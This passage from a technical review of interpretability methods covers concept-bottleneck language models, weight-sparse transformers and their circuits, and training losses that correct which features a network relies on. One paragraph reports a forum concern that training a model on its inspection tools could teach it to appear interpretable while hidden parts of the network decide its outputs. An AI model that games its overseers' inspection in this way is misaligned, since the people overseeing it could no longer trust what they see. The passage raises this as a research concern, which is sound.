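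These experiments are the best evidence on how much the concept layer worsens performance, because each pair of models shares its data and basic architecture. The paper describes the range of compute as three orders of magnitude, but the four amounts of compute used to fit the concept models differ by a factor of only about 30. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. This shows that the loss of such models is fairly predictable, but it doesn't show what loss an 8-billion-weight model without the layer would have reached.

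The next table compares Steerling with older models of similar size. The compute figures are approximate, and the two averages cover different sets of benchmarks. Instruction training teaches a model to answer requests.

| Model | Training compute | Average before instruction training | Average after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
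| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 | Not reported |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues say Steerling scores within about 10% of these models on average and outperforms those with comparable compute. The second claim holds for LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but not for LLaDA, which is the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model. LLaDA leads Steerling by 10 points before instruction training and 21 points after.

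The concept layer may not be responsible for this gap. Steerling was trained with half as much compute, and its main training run included little mathematics or code. The later part of that run also included predicting text with most of the words masked, and Steerling's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Training on a further 150 billion tokens raised the score from about 30% to 46%, compared with 66% for LLaDA.

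### How much of the prediction the concepts carry

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a prediction by comparing the sizes of the three contributions:

concept share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the toy example, this is 6.1 / 8 = 76%. For Steerling, it was 85% after the main training run, 88% after the additional training, and 89% after instruction training.

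This measure has two problems. First, large contributions can cancel out. If the known concepts contribute 10, the unknown ones −9 and the residual 1, the concept share is 95%, but the total score is only 2 and the residual supplies half of it.

The bigger problem is that the measure combines known and unknown concepts. Only the known ones have names from the start, and training pushes the unknown ones to copy whatever the known ones leave out. Guide Labs also found that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That suggests the residual carries little information, but the unknown concepts may carry it instead. Removing the unknown concepts as well would show how well the model performs with the named concepts alone.

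Some unknown concepts turn out to be easy to understand. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken text encoding. People have to work out these meanings after training, as they do for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Another test is to add a concept's embedding to the hidden states in the earlier layers and see whether the text changes. Guide Labs tried this with 72 concepts after the main training run, and used Mistral to rate how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2. Adding the embedding scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the less common concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers added them.

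They then trained the model to activate concepts added in this way and to use the associated words, which helped raise the scores to 1.25 and 1.06. This makes the concepts more useful as controls. But a model that has learned to respond to an added concept does not necessarily rely on that concept when it writes normally.

### What "inherently interpretable" means here

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. The first three concern the model's computation, and the last two what people can learn from the explanation.

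| Condition | Requirement | Main source in Steerling |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The explanation uses variables that are part of the computation | The concept layer |
| Agreement | It predicts the effect of a change to within a set tolerance | The linear output layer |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for such changes | Training on masked words |
| Interpretation | The description of each variable is accurate | Concept labels and the concept loss |
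| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Losses that shrink the residual |

The definition doesn't fix the tolerance or the required share, so a model can meet it for one choice of these values and fail it for another. An exact sum helps with the first two conditions but not the fourth. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct even though its name leaves out the gender information.

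Soon after the release, simulus, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected to any training on concept labels. In *simulus shortform*, simulus asked interpretability researchers to comment on the model and called the method an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the tools used to inspect it. Such training can teach the model to look good when inspected with those tools. simulus feared that Steerling could appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

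The June 2026 paper does not mention this comment, but its nativeness condition partly answers it. The concepts are part of the sum that produces each score, so changing one while keeping the rest fixed changes the output. The concept loss also rewards the model for recognising what a text is about, which does little to encourage concealment. The objection would be stronger against a future method the paper proposes, in which training rewards a model for the concepts it uses to make decisions. A model could then learn to activate approved concepts while other parts of the network determined the answer.

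Madsen and colleagues limit their claim to specific questions about inputs, concepts and training data. They do not claim that people can understand the whole model, and the company's summary calls Steerling "not a fully transparent model". The release announcement described tracing an output to the training data that "drove" it. The paper is more cautious, saying that the system finds training texts similar to the output but does not show that they influenced it.

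The 32 layers below the concept layer are as opaque as those of an ordinary transformer. They might select "goal" because of a memorised phrase, and activate "football" only because the text is about football. The concept layer would still attribute 3.6 points to "football". Explaining how the model arrived at "goal" would require understanding the layers underneath, which is the aim of weight-sparse transformers.

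## Language models with sparse weights

A weight-sparse transformer is a language model trained with nearly all of its weights held at zero. Each part of the model has only a few connections, so a person can more easily follow how the layers compute an answer. Training needs only ordinary text, so no one has to label concepts or mark correct reasons.

In an ordinary transformer, called dense, almost every weight is nonzero and a neuron can connect to thousands of others. Most neurons also respond to many unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts:

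football = (1, 0), cooking = (0, 1), weather = (0.7, 0.7)

The first neuron is active for both football and weather, so its activity alone doesn't reveal the topic. A later unit can detect weather by multiplying each neuron's activation by 0.7 and checking whether the sum exceeds 0.8. The sum is 0.98 for weather and 0.7 for football or cooking. The unit is wrong only when football and cooking occur together, which gives 1.4. If this is rare, sharing neurons causes few errors, but it makes the neurons hard to interpret.

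The weather detector needs a connection to both neurons, so when connections are scarce, it can be more efficient to give weather its own neuron.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models with sparse weights at OpenAI. The models, which resemble the 2019 language model GPT-2, learned to predict the next token of Python code.

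After each training step, the algorithm keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two of four weights, (0.9, −0.1, 0.3, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). The next step can still change the zeroed weights, so one of them can replace a kept weight by exceeding its absolute value. The algorithm starts with a dense network and gradually keeps fewer weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

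The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the values at each point in the network to be active at once. They left one part dense, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, the parts of a model that perform a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code.

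A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention layer, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one of the channels that carry information between layers. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. To find a small circuit, a pruning algorithm learns an on–off switch for every node by minimising

task loss + k × number of nodes switched on

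where k sets how strongly the algorithm favours small circuits. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training data. For example, a node that is 3 after a double quotation mark, −3 after a single one and 0 elsewhere would stay near 0, so it could no longer tell the rest of the model which mark came first. Like the word selectors in rationale models, the switches need an approximate gradient.

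The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Gao and colleagues then counted the edges in each circuit and took the geometric mean over the 20 tasks. At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing only a circuit's nodes severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

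### How one model closes a quotation

A Python string that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It begins with two neurons in the first layer, a quote detector and a quote classifier. The detector is positive for either kind of opening mark, while the classifier is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

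A later attention head carries this information to the end of the string. An attention head scores how well a query from the current position matches a key from each position so far, and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then averages the values at those positions, weighted by the shares. In this head, the key comes from the quote detector and the value from the quote classifier.

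In a toy version, the code so far is print("hello and the query is always 1.

| Token | Key (quote detector) | Share of attention | Value (quote classifier) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| (" | 4 | 0.96 | 2 | 1.93 |
| hello | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The total is positive, so the model closes the string with a double quotation mark. If the string had opened with a single quotation mark, the value would be −2 and the total −1.93.

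The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 edges in total, and the model uses nine of them for this task. Some nodes in the circuit also respond to other things in the training data, so the names "quote detector" and "quote classifier" fit this task better than the model's general behaviour.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head classifies the list as nested if the average is high. With two open brackets, the average falls from 0.2 over 10 tokens to 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did, even without pruning. They also made it close a simple list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.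 These correct predictions of the full model's behavior on new inputs are stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

This circuit is less cleanly separated from the rest of the model. Its six channels have 283 edges, and the researchers left out another 59 channels and neurons, which have 1,217 more edges.

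### What sparsity costs

Allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the network without adding nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable, since each neuron then has fewer connections and training has more possible connections to choose from. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this limit. Steerling, by comparison, has 8 billion weights.

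Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, while the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for such blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. One of the researchers writes in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that sparse weights guarantee sparse interactions but come at "a terrible cost".

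Gao and colleagues hope to build interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for the same mechanisms in larger dense models. They do not expect anyone to train leading models with sparse weights. They also trained sparse models alongside a small dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. In one test, they changed a sparse model's quote-type channel from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

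### Do the circuits match the full model?

Pruning searches for a small set of nodes that gives the right answers, but the full model may get those answers differently. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, but only two of them did on a third task, where the difference was also smaller.

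Drori then tried a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence beginning with a male name and "when" after one beginning with a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but a small, accurate circuit doesn't prove that the full model uses it.

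Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One separated questions from statements only in the pruned model. In another circuit, an attention head focused on the name in the original model but spread its attention evenly over the sentence in the pruned one.

The most direct test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these produced circuits that used only this wrong rule. The rule fails when both people have the same gender, but the original model still gave the right pronoun in 81% of those cases.

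One cause may be normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard size. Suppose the full model has a signal of 0.5 for the right answer and 5 for everything else. Rescaling to length 1 shrinks the right answer's signal to 0.1. If pruning leaves 0.1 for each, the same step raises the right answer's signal to 0.71. When Drori kept the original model's scale during pruning, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so keeping the scale doesn't fully solve the problem.

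These results do not transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero rather than to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but suggests in hindsight that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for "he" or "she" would have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had already written that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test, but argued that it was unlikely to make circuits look better than they were, because unusual internal values should harm performance much more often than help it.

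One commenter on the post called the evidence that nodes change their role "very crisp" but reported that, in their own group's experiments, replacing nodes with zeros had generally led to larger circuits than replacing them with averages. Another proposed letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit passes only if it works for the worst choice. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

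Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, took some of these problems into account in a study of image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained networks, limited the effect of normalisation, and compared circuits that matched their own models equally well. Circuits in the pruned networks had slightly more nodes than those in the dense network. They had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, but only because the whole network had fewer weights.

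Gao and colleagues' measure could have the same flaw, since they count edges. But Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. OpenAI also trained its models with sparse weights instead of removing weights afterwards, and the sparsest kept a far smaller share of their weights than Zhang's did. Zhang's result is therefore mainly a reason not to assume that removing weights from a trained network will make its decisions simpler.

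### Naming the parts

Sparse training does not label the parts of a model, so the human work that concept labels require before training has to be done afterwards. Someone must choose the tasks, decide what each node represents and check the description. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they explained, which they had chosen because they looked simple. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), that large parts of the sparse models' computation "remain uninterpreted".

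In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used a language model to label the weights of a sparse transformer. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large sample of text the transformer's predictions changed most. The language model then proposed up to 100 short rules, written as computer code, for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a three-digit number".

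To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

For example, if the normal loss is 2.000, removing the weight might raise it to 2.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies then lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9, or 90% of the damage. A second test restored the weight only where the rule did not apply. If the loss is then 2.009, recovery is 0.1. A weight passed if recovery was at least 0.75 with its best rule and at most 0.25 with the opposite rule. The best rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, which excluded a rule that always applies.

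The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed when tested on text the language model had not seen. The stricter test required a reliably high average score over ten further samples.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model of stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of stories, same architecture | 9.0% | 1.5% |
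| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Weights in sparse models are clearly easier to describe, but most of their nonzero weights still failed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of weights in these models have an explanation, which is true only if we count the weights that are zero. The pass rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

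A rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Rules can still make a neuron's name more specific. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model seemed to detect numbers, and the rules for its nine input weights separated numbers with one, two and three digits. Some weights may also have failed because their role depends on meaning or on a long passage, which these rules could not express.

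Limiting how many neurons are active at once also makes them easier to describe. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. In each layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons could be active at a time. A language model described 100 neurons and then used each description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. In 15 further examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

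### Sparse circuits in ordinary models

Dense models may be easier to break down into small circuits than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Many earlier comparisons had used the outputs of its feed-forward layers, where the neurons' signals are already mixed. Measuring the neurons just before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's effect made them as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly.

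A small number of neurons can still have many connections. In a similar test on Llama, keeping over 80% of the behaviour took roughly 100,000 edges, compared with nine in OpenAI's quotation circuit. The tasks and model sizes differ too much for a direct comparison, but the Llama circuit is too large to draw by hand.

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their program found 257 important neurons, which a language model had already described. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, so at least some of the names were useful. This explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, and Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for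 a person to interpret easily.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, add sparse connections to a model after training. They replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

This creates intermediate units between the inputs and outputs. A unit might read only inputs 1 and 4, compute z = 0.5x₁ − 0.8x₄, and add 1.2z to output 2. This unit has three edges. The matrix's output is the sum of the contributions from all such units. The algorithm limits the total number of nonzero entries in A and B and adjusts those entries to match the original outputs on a sample of text.

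When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model, its loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero values lowered this to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained with sparse weights from the start. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training the sparse model, not counting the text already used to train GPT-2. Both models kept about a third of their weights, so the comparison does not show whether the method works when only 1 in 1,000 weights is kept, as in OpenAI's sparsest models. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time in their main tests of larger models, including one with 27 billion weights.

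Researchers also have to label the new units. For a task that involves comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues looked at the 20 passages that most strongly activated each of six important units. Four units seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or named entities. They treat these labels as hypotheses and warn that a unit may have several meanings or depend on other units.

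## Loss terms that correct which features a model relies on

Sparse weights make a network's computation easier to trace, but the network can still rely on a shortcut. Someone who has spotted the shortcut, or who knows which evidence the network should use, can add that knowledge to the training loss. In the linear example with a bird and a background, penalising the background's weight was enough to make the model rely on the bird. A deep network has no single weight for the background, so researchers penalise an attribution instead. This works only if changing the attribution also changes what the network relies on.

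### Penalising gradients on features marked as irrelevant

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from annotations of incorrect explanations. For each training example, a mask A has a 1 for every input that should not matter and a 0 for the rest. Training minimises

label loss + λ Σ (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σₖ log pₖ)²

where x_d is one input and pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The second term grows when a small change to a marked input would change the log probabilities. An example without marks has a mask of zeros, so it contributes only to the label loss.

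A logistic model shows what this does. It turns the score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ into a probability of "waterbird", p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where x₁ is the bird and x₂ the background. When s changes, log p changes at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) at the rate −p. Their sum therefore changes with the background at the rate w₂(1 − 2p). If the mask marks the background, the penalty for one photograph is

w₂²(1 − 2p)²

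The table applies this to a waterbird on water (x₁ = x₂ = 1) with λ = 0.01. The last column shows each model's prediction for a landbird on water.

| Weights (bird, background) | Label loss | Penalty | Total loss | Probability of "waterbird" for the landbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 3.2) | 0.018 | 9.52 | 0.113 | 0.92 |
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | 3.72 | 0.055 | 0.50 |
| (4, 0) | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.02 |

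All three models fit the training photograph equally well, and the penalty is lowest for the one that ignores the background. But the factor (1 − 2p)² is zero when p = 0.5, so training can also lower the penalty by making every prediction 50:50. Only the label loss prevents this. Ross and colleagues found that when λ is so large that the label loss becomes negligible, the network does no better than guessing.

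Accuracy on held-out data, the usual criterion for choosing λ, fails here because the held-out data normally contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two loss terms are about the same size, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

The main test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of training images right but only 55% of test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on normal digits.

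A second test measured how many marked images the method needs. The images were 5 × 5 grids of coloured pixels, and two rules separated the classes perfectly: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Without marks, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, made it switch to the other rule. With fewer marked images or a weaker penalty, it often used a mix of both rules.

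Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included them. With random sampling, a batch of 256 images would have contained fewer than one of the 50 on average, so many training steps would have had no penalty.

Marks can also reduce the number of training examples a network needs. When the mask covered everything except the corners, which amounts to a ground-truth explanation, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

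### Finding other explanations without marks

Ross and colleagues propose find-another-explanation for cases where nobody knows in advance which features a model should not rely on. The method trains a first network normally and computes its input gradients on every training image. It then marks the pixels whose gradients are above a threshold, such as 67% of the largest gradient, and trains a second network with a penalty on its gradients at those pixels. Each later network avoids the pixels that any earlier network mainly relied on. The process stops when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, and an expert chooses among the networks.

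In the logistic example, suppose the first model has weights of 0.8 on the bird and 3.2 on the background. The bird's gradient is a quarter of the background's, so the method marks only the background, and the second model has to use the bird. But if the first model has a weight of 2 on each, the method marks both features and leaves the second model with nothing useful.

On the coloured grids, the second network found the other rule and the third did no better than guessing, as expected with only two rules. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained on normal digits, although no one had marked which features to ignore. Some later networks went back to using the grey squares. An expert therefore has to choose among the networks, because accuracy on data that contain the shortcut doesn't show which networks avoid it.

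### Penalising contributions instead of gradients

A gradient treats each input separately, but some shortcuts involve groups of inputs. Rieger and colleagues therefore penalise scores from contextual decomposition, a method that splits the values in every layer into a part β that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a part γ for everything else. At the output, the two parts add up to the score. In the linear example, with the background as the group, β = w₂x₂ and γ = w₁x₁. In a deep network, the method applies a splitting rule at each layer in turn. The explanation loss is

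λ Σ |β − target|

with a target of zero for a group that should not matter. Computing β takes only a forward pass through the network, whereas a gradient penalty requires the gradient of a gradient.

In the skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches, the penalty helped only slightly. On test images without patches, it raised AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 and F1 from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the patched photographs out of the training set gave an AUC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.59, which supports Tao and Shokri's advice to delete a known shortcut where possible. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered AUC to 0.75, but the comparison is not quite fair because the researchers had to train that network with small batches and a low learning rate due to memory limits.

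These photographs contained a second shortcut. By a rough count, a ruler or other measuring tool appeared in 13% of the cancerous cases and 5% of the harmless ones. Nobody had marked these tools, so the networks learned to use them as a cue both with and without the penalty.

Contextual decomposition helped most clearly when the shortcut was colour. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour during training, and the colours are reversed at test time. An ordinary network's test accuracy was 0.2%. Because a single pixel shows colour but not shape, Rieger and colleagues penalised the contributions of single pixels, which raised accuracy to 31.0%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy stayed at 0.2%, and a third method reached 10.0% only by giving the same answer every time. On Decoy MNIST, where the shortcut has a specific location, the gradient penalty did slightly better than contextual decomposition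 (99.0% against 97.2%).

Whether contextual decomposition saves computation depends on the setting. On Decoy MNIST, it took 17.1 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 11.2 for the gradient penalty, and used more memory. It needs less computation when researchers freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and train only the last few.

The target can also be nonzero. Rieger and colleagues trained a network on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants to give race more importance, so that it would learn how race relates to the other features. Among people who did not reoffend, the share the network wrongly flagged fell from 47% to 39% for Black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants, with similar accuracy. Hiding race from the network gave 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

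### Correcting explanations during training

All these methods need marks before training starts, although nobody yet knows what the network will get wrong. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, instead collect corrections while the network learns. Their method, CAIPI, repeats a loop:

1. The program selects an informative example, usually one on which the model is uncertain.
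2. It shows a user the example, the model's prediction and an explanation.
3. The user corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation is not, the user marks the parts that should not matter.
4. The program adds the feedback to the training set and retrains the model.

CAIPI's explanations come from LIME, a post-hoc method that hides different parts of the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a small linear model to the results. Suppose the model classifies a duck correctly but LIME highlights the lake. After the user marks the lake as irrelevant, CAIPI makes several copies of the photograph with the lake replaced by something else and keeps the label "waterbird". With five copies per mark, marking the lake and the sky adds ten training examples. Because CAIPI changes the data instead of the loss, it works with any kind of model.

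At first, the model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the user's attention to the wrong things. Teso and Kersting suggest showing explanations only after some initial training.

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski and colleagues, 2020) replaced the copies with an explanation loss. According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022), this version uses Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heat map from one of the network's layers, and penalises any importance the map assigns to parts that users have marked. This avoids storing extra images and trains large models faster. Schramowski and colleagues used it to stop networks from relying on shortcuts when analysing images of plants taken at many wavelengths of light.

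Teso and colleagues argue that interaction greatly reduces the annotation required, because users respond only to mistakes the model makes. ProtoPDebug uses the same principle to correct prototypes. Teso and colleagues also cite a comparison of several correction losses in which no method was best on every measure.

### Moving attributions towards marked evidence

If someone has marked the right evidence, it seems natural to train the network to have large gradients there. Ross and colleagues decided against this because nobody knows how large the gradients should be. In the logistic model with weights (4, 0), the probability of "waterbird" changes with the bird at the rate

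4p(1 − p)

This is 1 when p = 0.5 but 0.08 when p = 0.98. A confident, correct prediction that depends entirely on the bird therefore has a small gradient. A loss that required a gradient of 1 would push the model to be less sure. For an irrelevant feature, the right target is zero at every level of confidence.

Later methods avoid the problem by comparing the pattern of an attribution with the marks and ignoring its overall size. In *Taking a HINT* (2019), Selvaraju and colleagues used a ranking loss to train networks that answer questions about images. The loss penalises a network if its gradients rank the regions of an image differently than people do.

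*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combines cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, with three other objectives.

| Objective | What the extra loss penalises |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Wrong answers when the network sees only the marked evidence |
| Uncertainty | Confident answers when the marked evidence is missing |
| Invariance | Attribution outside the marked evidence |
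| Alignment | Low cosine similarity between the attribution and the marks |

Sufficiency and uncertainty change what the network sees during training. Invariance and alignment constrain its attributions.

The last two losses differ when a network uses only some of the marked regions. Suppose a photograph has three regions (head, body and lake), the marks are (1, 1, 0), and the network uses only the head, so its attribution is (1, 0, 0). The invariance loss is zero because none of the attribution falls on the lake. But the cosine similarity between the attribution and the marks is only 0.71, so the alignment loss pushes the network to use the body as well, which is a mistake if the head alone identifies the species.

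Human marks may also have imprecise boundaries or miss part of the evidence, and they are usually yes-or-no values, while attributions vary continuously. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes RES, a loss designed to tolerate all three problems, and reports that it outperformed two earlier methods on such marks.

Training tolerates marks on the wrong thing only to a limited extent. In one experiment in *From Attribution to Action*, SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, supplied the targets for a classifier's heat maps. On four collections of photographs, accuracy was 0.1 to 2.7 points lower than without targets. SAM was not trained for the classification task, and its outlines sometimes covered the surroundings instead of the object. Using each pixel's brightness as the target gave higher accuracy than SAM on all four collections.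 The paper states that both kinds of target helped, but its own figures show that SAM's targets lowered accuracy on these photographs.

### Early evidence on behaviour

Matching the marks is useful only if the network's answers improve when the shortcut stops working. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on chest X-rays. For one task, detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two image collections, while 90% of those in the test set came from the other. For the second task, detecting pneumonia, the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The masks marked the relevant part of the image.

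They compared several ways to use the masks. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. In the logistic model this gradient is w₂, so the penalty doesn't vanish when the model gives both classes equal probability. ActDiff penalises the difference between the network's internal values for the full image and those for a copy whose background pixels are shuffled. The simplest method trains only on the shuffled copies. In the table, "overlap" measures how well the input gradients match the masks, from 0 to 1. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

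| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Images with shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

Networks whose attributions matched the masks better were not reliably better classifiers. For enlarged hearts, the network trained on shuffled backgrounds had the highest AUC, although its attributions matched the masks no better than the ordinary network's. For pneumonia, GradMask's attributions matched the masks best, but it classified no better than chance. ActDiff had the highest AUC, although its attributions overlapped the masks slightly less than the ordinary network's.

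Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can learn a pattern from inside the mask that also occurs outside it, and then respond to it in both places. The mask may also contain shortcuts. When they removed the shift between training and test data, most of the methods didn't help, and some made performance much worse. On the heart task, ActDiff's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.93 for training on labels alone. The datasets were small and the shifts extreme, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other settings.

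Tao and Shokri suggest that results may also be weak because the label loss and the explanation loss can push the weights in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Their method alternates between the two losses. One step trains the whole network on the labels. The other passes the network a copy of the image containing only the marked evidence, and trains a single added layer to make the full image's internal features resemble the copy's. Like ActDiff, this method constrains the network's internal values rather than its attributions.

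They trained networks on drawings of foxes with triangular heads and cats with round ones, then showed them plain triangles and circles to test whether they had learned the intended rule. After training on 100 drawings, ordinary networks were right 62.3% of the time, networks trained with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues 60.6%, and networks trained with their own method 81.3%. With 1,000 drawings, the figures were 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%. The advantage disappeared when foxes made up only a tenth of the 1,000 drawings.

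The most favourable evidence for constraining attributions comes from Ying and colleagues. They trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly. The shifted test used a different mix of question types from the training data, which made answers harder to guess from the wording.

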